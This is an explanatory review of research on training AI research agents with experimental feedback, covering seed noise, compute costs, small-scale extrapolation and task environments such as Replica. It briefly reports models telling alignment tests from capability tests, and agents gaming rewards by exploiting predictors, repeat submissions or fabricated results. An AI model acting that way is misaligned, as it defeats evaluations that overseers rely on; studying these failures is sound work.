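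The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that the records' savings in arithmetic operations closely track their savings in time, so the speedups come mostly from better training methods rather than better use of the chips. A fast time doesn't show that a kernel's output is correct, which needs a separate test, or that the gain will carry over to different hardware.

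Memory use and operation counts have hardly any noise. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^9 \times 2\times10^{10} = 1.2\times10^{20}$ operations, and multiplying by the price of computing gives the cost. But these quantities trade off against one another. When Chen and colleagues deepened their networks, giving the added layers their own weights yielded the multiplier of 1.55. Reusing existing weights yielded only 1.36 but needed no more parameters than a standard model. A program can rank the two designs only after a person decides how much compute a gigabyte of memory is worth.

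### Comparisons between two methods

When two methods are compared using only one run each, the difference between their scores can be partly due to the random seed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses from five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. Varying only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much spread as varying both. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation, since repeated runs in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) with nominally the same seed had losses up to 0.0029 apart.

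If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the true difference between the methods, a standard approximation for the number of runs per method is

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The figures below are illustrative and assume normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. A team that has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs needs one or two more runs.

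| True difference | Runs needed per method | Chance that one run of each favours the better method |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 92% |
| σ | 16 | 76% |
| σ/2 | 63 | 64% |
| σ/4 | 252 | 57% |

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats between runs of small models. A difference of that size can matter. If the reducible loss is 1 nat and $\alpha$ is 0.05, it equals the gain from about 7% more compute, and detecting it reliably takes 32 training runs.

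Few teams pay to repeat a training run many times. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports results from single runs because of their cost. Its only check of how much scores vary between runs repeated just the last tenth of training. The average score varied by 0.1 points, but this doesn't include any variation from the first nine tenths.

A better design can use the same runs for many comparisons. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* switched training ingredients on and off in 16 combinations, with two seeds for each, so every comparison uses all 32 runs, 16 on each side. After a correction for making 15 comparisons at once, differences above about 0.0043 nats can be distinguished from noise. However, the measured effect of one ingredient can include a joint effect of four others.

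Noisy comparisons are less of a problem for training an AI agent than for a scientist who wants to know whether one particular method works. A reward that is higher for the better method 76% of the time still pushes the agent in the right direction on average, because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out over many attempts. But each attempt requires at least one training run.

Running more seeds cannot fix an unfair comparison, because a good method with badly chosen settings can lose every time. Chen and colleagues cite work in which an optimiser called Muon gave a 40% gain in compute efficiency over the standard AdamW at every scale tested, provided that researchers adjusted its settings correctly as models grew. To keep their own comparison fair, Chen and colleagues tuned a separate training recipe for each of their designs.

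### Replication of a published result

A program scores a replication by rerunning a published recipe and checking whether the new result is close enough to the original. The margin has to allow for variation between random seeds, which the original paper may not have measured. *ReScraper* (2026) is unusual in repeating its training runs. It compares two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on data from each. It did this only at that size because larger runs cost too much. The average scores on a combined benchmark were 0.154 and 0.142, and every run with the better data scored higher than every run with the other.

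That ranking is secure, but the individual scores vary with the random seed. The main results include only one run for the weaker dataset, which scored 0.139, while a run with another seed scored 0.145. Someone replicating the work could therefore get a score 4% above the published one by changing only the seed. Even a successful replication confirms only that the recipe produces the score, not why it does or whether the original comparison was fair.

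### Results without a score

Explanations are harder to check than the measurements they explain. Chen and colleagues predicted the loss of a model trained with eight times as much compute as any run used to fit their curves, and a program can verify that its loss matched the predicted curve. They interpret the gain in terms of "computational depth", the number of layers that meaningfully influence the output for a given budget. New experiments could count against this interpretation, but if a rival explanation predicted the same curve, measuring loss could not show which was right.

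Safety properties are claims about what a model will not do. A test can reveal a failure, but a clean result covers only the situations tested. Even in those situations, the result may be unreliable if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, whose work METR's *Notes* summarise, used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake.

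Every score a research direction produces can be a poor measure of its value. Patel and Han estimated that, in runs of $10^{19}$ operations, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better models improved it 3.7-fold. An agent rewarded for measured efficiency would choose to work on data. Patel and Han think measured efficiency is probably the wrong way to value the work on models, whose main contribution was to keep much larger runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not appear in small runs.

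## Are experiments cheap and fast enough to serve as feedback?

An agent can learn from an experiment only after somebody has paid for it and it has finished. Developers can make a training run smaller, but then the score measures how a small model performs, and researchers want to know what will work on a big one.

### The cost of slow attempts

Suppose each attempt at a research task ends in an experiment that takes 40 hours on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. The agent makes 1,000 attempts, the developer updates its weights, and the cycle repeats 100 times. That takes

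$$100 \times 1{,}000 \times 40 = 4{,}000{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

or 8 million dollars at an assumed price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour. With 1,000 GPUs, every attempt in a batch can run at once, but each update still has to wait 40 hours for its batch. One after another, the 100 updates take 4,000 hours, or about 167 days. Buying more GPUs doesn't help, because the next batch has to come from the updated model. If an attempt takes one hour, the same schedule needs 100,000 GPU-hours and finishes in 100 hours, a little over four days. A large AI company could pay either bill, but it can't buy back the half-year.

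Forty hours is not extreme. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on records of over 2,600 experiments, which took more than 171,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, an average of about 66 hours per experiment. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent needed eight chips for 16 hours to train each model with 1.2 billion parameters, and two machines for about three days to train each model with 3 billion.

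Training runs for leading models take months. Epoch AI found that their length had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If each update to an agent required the result of a nine-month run, a hundred updates would take 75 years, so the feedback has to come from smaller runs.

### Asynchronous training and shorter tasks

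In practice, attempts vary in length, and a batch has to wait for its slowest attempt. In asynchronous training, each worker starts a new attempt as soon as it finishes one, while a separate process keeps updating the model. Group relative policy optimization makes this harder because it scores each attempt against others at the same problem, so it has to wait for those to finish. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a method that drops the comparison and trains on each attempt as soon as it arrives.

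Asynchronous training doesn't reduce the 4 million GPU-hours, but it lets a developer use more chips at once. With 10,000 GPUs, the 100,000 attempts could finish in about 400 hours. The model would then be updated every four hours, so by the time a 40-hour attempt finished, the version that produced it would be ten updates old. Small lags seem harmless. In *DORA* (2026), fresh answers passed 58.9% of the time and answers one update old passed 55.6%, but the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems take longer, so their answers are more often out of date. This is weak evidence about a lag of ten updates. Discarding the oldest attempts may throw out the harder problems, as noted in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026).

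Variable run times also distort what an agent learns. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small language model on competitions from the website Kaggle in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. On one text-classification task, the model wrote faster and faster programs until it settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second but scored worse than slower methods. A one-minute program can return sixty results in the time an hour-long program returns one, so it gets sixty times as many updates. Yang and her colleagues cancelled this bias by multiplying each update by the program's run time.

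*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) reintroduces a preference for speed, but controls how strong it is. The method subtracts from each score the running time multiplied by an estimate of how much reward the agent could earn per hour. If that rate is 0.05, a score of 0.80 after four hours counts as 0.60, and a score of 0.75 after one hour counts as 0.70. Within a fixed time budget, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 19% on Kaggle tasks and 86% on training a small language model. This is sensible for a team with a deadline, but it also teaches the agent to avoid long experiments unless they raise the score enough to offset the deduction.

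Shrinking the tasks saves more time. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples, which made each step over 13 times faster. The same speedup would cut the 167 days above to about 13. Agents trained on these tasks won medals in real Kaggle competitions 20% to 67% more often than agents that had only imitated examples, so at least some of the skill carried over.

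Skipping the experiment takes the least compute. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a second language model predicts how much a proposed change would help, and the prediction becomes the reward. Each attempt then needs only one model call, but the reward is no longer based on a measured result, so an agent can learn to propose changes that the predictor overrates. The method caps the predicted gains and ranks repeated proposals below all valid new ones, because a repeat could otherwise earn a high reward while providing no new information.

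Models that predict experimental results need real experiments too. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, lessons from past experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new changes in the same setting. Running time can also be hard to predict. *MLE-World* (2026), which forecasts what a machine-learning program will do when it runs, performed worst on programs that would run out of time.

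### Do small experiments predict large ones?

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. It trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. It then measured how often comparing small models correctly identified the better of two collections, as judged by the average score of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten benchmarks.

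Models of 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so such a run takes only about 2% of the computing of a large one. None of the eight versions of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes gave better decisions for the same computing, though in principle they should, because they use the trend across sizes as well as the level.

With 300 possible pairs, 80% accuracy means about 60 wrong choices. Some of these were probably near-ties, because scores at the largest size varied between seeds by as much as 2 percentage points. Accuracy also depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were not much better than guessing unless they came from a partly finished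 full-size run.

A misleading result caused by using a small model harms an agent's training more than one caused by an unlucky random seed, because the effects of seeds average out over repeated runs. If a method is better at small scale but worse at large scale, repeating the small run gives the same misleading result, and the agent learns to prefer that method.

Such reversals can happen with a small increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. On a dataset derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions beat 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters 24 was better by 0.139 nats, far more than the usual differences between seeds.

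**Optimisers.** Inventors of new optimisers have mostly claimed pretraining speeds 1.4 to 2 times those of AdamW, the standard optimiser. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of four sizes. They tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped, then calculated how much more text AdamW would have needed to reach each rival's loss.

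| Model size | Best speed-up over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | 1.4× |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1× |
| 7 billion (extrapolated, for Muon only) | none: slightly higher loss than AdamW |

Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training twice as fast. Scoring half-finished runs to get feedback sooner was also misleading, because two optimisers' loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run.

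Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. When they used their rules to adjust settings for wider and deeper networks, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when they used the wrong rules.

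Wen and colleagues had also extrapolated their settings to the largest size, but they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Poorly chosen settings may therefore explain some of the decline they saw. Neither team tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters. An agent that ran the same comparison could have been rewarded for either conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 published modifications of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two gave a statistically significant improvement after correcting for the number of tests. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds. Nine modifications finished training at the larger size. Each still helped or hurt as it had at the smaller size, but the ranking of the seven helpful ones changed completely.

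Most of those seven gains were close to the noise, so we would expect some change in their ranking. Even so, the result suggests that small runs are more reliable for checking whether a change helps than for picking the best of several helpful changes. Zhao and colleagues used one recipe for every model, so some of the failures may be due to unsuitable settings.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small experiments have a bad reputation because researchers don't tune them enough. They found regular scaling laws down to 4 million parameters, but only after trying about 256 combinations of settings at each size. With 4 combinations there was no visible law, and with 64 the law was too imprecise to extrapolate well. Good settings are rarer for smaller models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1%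 at 134 million.

If a model and its training text grow in proportion, computing grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much computing as 65,536 runs at 4 million. A search of 256 tiny runs takes little computing by comparison, but it takes a lot to reward a single attempt this way. Each run takes up to an hour on one GPU, so the search could use 256 GPU-hours, more than six times the 40-hour attempt in the example. The runs can all go at once, though, so the search can finish within an hour.

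Lourie and colleagues also found that their laws held only up to about ten times the size they were fitted on. Beyond that, the predictions depended on the irreducible loss, and estimates of it varied greatly from one sample of runs to another. They tested their method on a question that had occupied researchers for nearly three years, whether a transformer's normalisation steps should come before or after its main operations. With a handful of billion-parameter runs, they concluded that the steps should come before, as researchers now accept. But if each design was assumed to have its own irreducible loss, the curves predicted that "after" would eventually do better. They decided between the two by weighing several kinds of evidence, such as which design was easier to tune, and a verifier would need a rule for weighing such evidence. They also exclude research on training data, where loss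 is a poor guide.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

A small experiment can correctly show that an idea helps but greatly underestimate how much. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for that gain by removing innovations one at a time from small models. The tested innovations together accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and the total was still less than 100-fold after adding estimates from other work.

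Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, in models of at most 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When extrapolated to the amounts of computing used in 2023, the gain from switching to early transformers was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and amount of text multiplied the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct.

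The extrapolation is very long, and the total is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. If the total is roughly right, an agent scored on small models would still have preferred the transformer, but would have had little reason to think it more important than several other improvements. The study also raises the possibility that some methods hurt performance at small scale but help at large scale. An agent that learned only from small runs would learn to reject these methods.

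### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

If the value of important ideas can be measured only in large runs, the supply of chips may limit research however many automated researchers a company has. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Companies behave as if experiments matter. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that most of the computing in AI development goes to things other than final training runs, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

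The reply is that better researchers would need less computing, because they would choose more promising experiments, design them to answer more questions, and learn more from small ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some support. It estimates the computing used to develop 36 innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that half would have been possible with just eight H100 chips. But the resources used for the innovations that needed more computing doubled every year. The list also includes only ideas that companies went on to use in very large runs, and those runs tested the ideas at scale.

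Economists describe the disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing $K$ and labour $L$ into research effort $F$:

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

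where $\gamma$ is the weight on computing. Suppose the weights are equal and labour grows 100-fold while the chips stay the same. With $\sigma=2$, research effort grows about 30-fold. With $\sigma=0.5$ it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could make it more than double.

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, computing and employees are good substitutes. This approach gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly (that is, if the returns parameter $r$ is above 1).

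They then measured computing by how many experiments near the size of leading models a company could afford. An hour of computing got cheaper over the decade, but leading models grew so fast that an experiment near their size got more expensive, even relative to wages. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

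Neither estimate is very reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different constant fraction would not affect the estimates, but a fraction that changed over the decade would. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments that each company could run, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The data also come from human researchers, who may be worse than future AI at learning from small runs.

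Their model includes that last possibility. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed reduction in run size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but a reduction that kept growing as AI improved would ease the bottleneck. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether AI can become better than the researchers who disagree about Muon at extrapolating from small runs to large ones.

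*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses intermediate assumptions, giving computing a weight of about two-thirds with $\sigma=1$. This cuts the estimated returns to research to about a third, below the level needed for an explosion. The post proposes that a company randomise compute budgets across similar teams and compare their progress.

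## How are machine-learning tasks made into training environments for AI agents?

To train an agent on research, a developer needs tasks that start from the same state every time, run without supervision, use a fixed amount of computing and end in a score. Machine-learning work rarely comes in that form. A published paper, for example, contains the answer to any task that asks an agent to reproduce its results. Developers building an environment spend much of their effort hiding the answer from the agent while keeping it available to the scorer.

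### The parts of an environment

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, define a task as

$$T=(q,\,d,\,\mathcal{C},\,\mathcal{V})$$

where $q$ is the task text, $d$ describes the dataset, $\mathcal{C}$ is starter code that already solves the problem to some degree, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the scorer, which turns any submission into a single number. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where its code can't affect anything else, and it has a budget. Cai and colleagues limit the number of rounds. Other designs limit hours or chips.

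One of the invented tasks in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* is to grade road damage from photographs. An attempt at such a task might go as follows:

1. The system starts a fresh sandbox and copies in the task text, labelled photographs for training and unlabelled ones for testing. The test labels stay outside.
2. The agent reads the text, looks at a few files and writes a program that trains an image classifier.
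3. The sandbox runs the program and returns its output, which may be an error message or the accuracy on some training photographs that the program held back.
4. The agent revises the program and runs it again, perhaps dozens of times, until it submits or runs out of budget.
5. The scorer compares the submitted predictions with the hidden labels and returns a number, say 0.74.
6. The training system turns that number into a reward, compares it with the rewards of other attempts at the same task, and updates the model. The update applies only to text the model wrote, not to the sandbox's replies.

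Each attempt needs its own sandbox because agents change files as they work. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) points out that if several attempts shared one, their changes would collide and corrupt the reward, which depends on the final state. The environment also has to record why an attempt got no score. The training gym in *Frontis-MA1* (2026) distinguishes crashes, timeouts and missing submissions from failures of the scorer. Without that distinction, a broken scorer could teach the model to avoid good programs.

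Cai and colleagues let an agent submit several times and count its best score, so an agent can raise its result by submitting often, without improving its work. If ten submissions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent noise, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

### Competitions with a numerical score

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a collection of past Kaggle competitions. The agent gets a competition's description and data, submits predictions, and earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. MLGym, from 2025, gives the agent a working baseline to improve and covers a wider range of problems, including many in reinforcement learning.

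Researchers built both as tests. A few dozen tasks can be enough for a test, but a model that trains on so few may memorise what works on each. In *MLE-Dojo*, Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) moved from testing towards training with an interactive version, in which agents get feedback as they experiment, debug and refine their solutions.

OpenMLE-Gym, the gym in *Frontis-MA1*, has 5,758 tasks from three sources. The few tasks hand-picked from papers and benchmarks are the most reliable. Kaggle competitions come with a problem and a metric that people wrote. Kaggle datasets are the most plentiful source, but a model has to invent the question, so quality varies more.

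For each competition, an automated pipeline downloads the files and writes a script that splits the labelled data into public and private parts. It then writes the scorer and tests it on a sample submission. If anything fails, the pipeline receives the error and can retry a limited number of times. A language model then reviews each task that runs and rejects those that a trivial rule could solve, that leak their answers or that have too little data to score reliably.

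Frontis-MA1, the model trained in this gym, learns to draft a program, improve one, debug one, and combine two. A separate search program decides which of these operations to apply and to which earlier program. Training raised the model's medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of MLE-bench, from 39.4% to 60.6%, with 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics card. The same search program ran in both cases, so the gain came from training the model. A stronger search program raised the rate further, to 71.2%.

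The skill also carried over somewhat to tasks outside Kaggle. On the NatureBench Lite benchmark, training raised the share of tasks on which the system matched the state of the art from 50% to 70%. But this training mostly teaches the model to write better programs. The hand-designed search still chooses which result to build on next, which is part of experimental taste.

### Tasks written by a language model

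Cai and colleagues automated the whole process of making tasks. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics, and the system searched the website Hugging Face for matching datasets, which left 914 topics. GPT-5 then wrote starter code and a scorer for each topic and tried the task itself. If the attempt produced an error or a score that wasn't a finite number, the system chose at random between having GPT-5 repair the code and having it start afresh, because repair alone tended to get stuck on a flawed design. This process produced 555 working tasks.

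This filter checks whether a task runs but doesn't test whether it is worth doing. In up to 256 attempts per task, GPT-5 improved on the baseline every time in 175 tasks and some of the time in 185. It produced valid solutions but no improvement in 123 tasks, and no valid solution in 72. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks range from ones within GPT-5's ability to ones beyond it. Some of the 195 tasks without an improvement may be hard, but others may have a faulty scorer or a baseline that can't be improved.

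The agents trained on these tasks don't learn from reward. They learn by imitating GPT-5, a stronger model. For each recorded attempt, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(h_t,a_t\mid\text{everything before step }t)$$

where $h_t$ is GPT-5's reasoning at step $t$ and $a_t$ is its action, so the smaller model learns to make the same moves more probable. The scorer only helps to choose which attempts to copy. About 34,000 attempts shrank to 17,000 after filtering, and the filter that worked best kept only those that beat the baseline. Under that filter, the 195 tasks that GPT-5 couldn't improve contribute no examples.

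Cai and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, and tested them on MLGym and on MLAgentBench, an older set of machine-learning tasks:

| Parameters | MLGym, before and after | Gain | MLAgentBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 → 0.963 | 5.7% | 0.000 → 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 → 0.973 | 9.1% | 0.044 → 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 → 0.984 | 5.9% | 0.126 → 0.420 |

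The MLGym gains are modest and noisy. At 8 billion parameters the gain was 0.081, while the standard deviation across the three evaluation seeds was 0.037 before training and 0.066 after. In another experiment, which varied the training seed, the gains were 4.4% at 8 billion parameters and 4.0% at 14 billion. A weaker teacher, Qwen3-32B, produced gains of about 3%, but the standard deviation between seeds was more than ten times that.

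The new tasks also use MLGym's format, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that format, though the gains on MLAgentBench suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The untrained models often got stuck repeating ineffective edits, and the trained ones mostly escaped such loops. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that imitation teaches an agent to carry out and refine experiments but does not directly train it to explore or find anything new. They suggest reinforcement learning on the same tasks as the next step.

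*Synthetic Sandbox* uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose data are also invented. One model reduces a real task to its structure, so that sorting animal pictures can become grading road damage. It then makes up a hidden rule, such as damage severity depending on the share of pixels that lie on an edge, plus some noise. Another model writes code that generates the images and trains simple baselines on them to check that the rule can be learned. Shrinking real competitions instead would have changed their test sets, so results could no longer be compared with the human leaderboards.

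### Turning scores into useful rewards

A model can learn very little even from a correct scorer. Attempts of unequal length also make training harder, and asynchronous training handles this by not waiting for the slowest attempts to finish. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) go further in *INTELLECT-3* by loading updated weights in the middle of an attempt, so one version of the model may begin an experiment that a later version completes. They discard attempts that span too many versions.

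The reward is also sparse. An agent may take dozens of steps before it gets a single score, and a nearly correct program can get the same zero as one that fails to load its data. Yang and colleagues gave partial credit by having a second, fixed language model insert print statements into the agent's program to show how far it got before failing. Trained with this method and their correction for running time, a model of about 3 billion parameters did 22% better on average across 12 Kaggle tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was a much stronger model and worked inside AIDE, a leading agent program at the time, but had no training on the tasks. *Synthetic Sandbox* uses the scores of its baselines, which range from simple to sophisticated, as milestones that an agent can pass one by one.

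Scores from different tasks need a common scale. One task may measure accuracy, where higher is better, and another an error in dollars, where lower is better. *Frontis-MA1* flips the sign where necessary and then normalises the score. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group of attempts, as group relative policy optimization does, also removes the units, but it erases the size of the differences. With two attempts in a group, scores of 0.801 and 0.802 produce credits of −1 and +1, exactly as scores of 0.2 and 0.9 would. If the smaller difference comes from a random seed, the model learns as strongly from luck as it would from the larger difference. Ranking attempts against human entrants gives a more meaningful scale, but only for tasks on which many people have competed.

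Hiding the test labels doesn't prevent every leak. People often publish their solutions to Kaggle competitions, and a model's pretraining data may include them. Training tasks can also overlap with the benchmark later used to measure progress. OpenMLE-Gym excluded competitions that appear in MLE-bench. Cai and colleagues found that their task descriptions shared no eight-word sequence with those of the two benchmarks, and that only 6 of the 555 tasks were noticeably similar in meaning to a test task. Invented data are less prone to leaks because nobody has published solutions, but an agent might learn the kinds of rules that the generating model tends to make up.

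Tasks that are too hard waste the most computing. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. When they all fail, they get equal scores and the model learns nothing. It also learns nothing from tasks it always solves. Senghaas and colleagues sort problems into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the model solves them, control how many come from each pool, and drop any group of attempts that all had the same outcome.

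*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on 147 environments, including machine-learning and scientific research tasks. Its curriculum favours tasks on which the model is making progress. Training used only 30,509 of the 2.2 million available tasks. A developer with that many tasks can be selective, whereas one with a few hundred has to make the hard ones learnable.

### Replicating a figure from a paper

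Many research results have no leaderboard. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) instead builds tasks from published papers. The collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, a model finds a results figure and erases it from the paper, and the agent has to reproduce it by running the experiment. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning, while the 68 test tasks come from AI applied to science, such as weather forecasting and materials design.

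| Part | OpenMLE-Gym | ML-AutoResearch | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | Problem, metric and format | Problem written by GPT-5 | Paper without one figure, plus its caption |
| Data | Public part of a dataset | Hugging Face dataset, where needed | Whatever the agent can find or generate |
| Starter code | Sample submission | Working baseline | None, only standard libraries |
| Budget | Set for each task | Limited rounds | One hour on a seventh of an H200 chip |
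| Scorer | Program with private answers | Program written by GPT-5 | Model judge with a rubric and the original figure |

An hour is far too short for many of the original experiments, so the agent has to shrink them without losing what they were meant to show. Comparing the new figure with the original is not enough to score the attempt, because a properly run small experiment may give different numbers, and an agent could draw the right curve without running anything.

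Falck and colleagues therefore use a rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.7 writes it without seeing the original figure, so that it concentrates on the paper's claim and not on details such as the range of an axis. The agent never sees the rubric. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding program Codex, then has ten minutes to read the agent's files and transcript, rerun code if it wants to, and compare the result with the original. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five criteria:

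- how closely the figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements the method described
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed the rules and reported honestly

One rubric concerns a paper on how language models learn facts. The figure should show that training a model on facts about new people quickly damages its memory of facts about earlier ones, and that mixing in old data helps a little. An agent can get full marks for the claim if it reproduces most of this and clearly states what failed. It gets no marks for method if it trains a public model on unrelated text. The overall score is the plain average of the five criteria, so in principle an attempt that scores zero for honesty could still get 0.8 overall, although made-up results should also lose marks for method.

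### How well the judge agrees with people

Falck and colleagues asked researchers who had or were pursuing PhDs to rank six attempts at the same task. They then compared the researchers' rankings with those of the rubric judge and a simpler judge that used one prompt for every task. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

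| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge with itself, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and people | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric clearly makes scores vary less between runs. Averaging three runs of the rubric judge gives a reward about as steady as averaging eight runs of the simpler judge, which matters when every attempt has to be judged. The evidence that the rubric brings scores closer to people's judgments is much weaker. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The study used ten tasks on which the judges disagreed strongly, so agreement with people may be higher on ordinary tasks. People also disagree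 with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Still, if a judge's scores match each other far better than they match people's judgments, the judge may be measuring something other than what people value, and training will push the agent towards whatever the judge measures.

### Faraday

Faraday, the agent trained on Replica, is a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6. It plans experiments and interprets results but leaves the programming to Codex. For most of the training, attempts lasted half an hour and Codex ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Later attempts lasted an hour, with Codex running on GPT-5.5.

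Each of the 659 updates used eight attempts at each of ten tasks, for a total of about 53,000 attempts, or roughly 220 per training figure. Each experiment used only a seventh of an H200 chip, so together they took the equivalent of at most about 5,300 hours on a whole one. This excludes the computing for Faraday, Codex and the judge.

The judge also estimated how much each step contributed to the result, and training credited the steps accordingly. Early decisions and instructions to Codex tended to get more weight. This helps with a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit. When Falck and colleagues removed these weights late in training, performance collapsed after 50 updates.

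Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and on 60% of the test tasks. Its average on the test tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. The untrained Qwen model had the same access to Codex and did worst of all the agents, so that access doesn't explain Faraday's lead. Falck and colleagues also had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the judge's comments, but this did little to close the gap.

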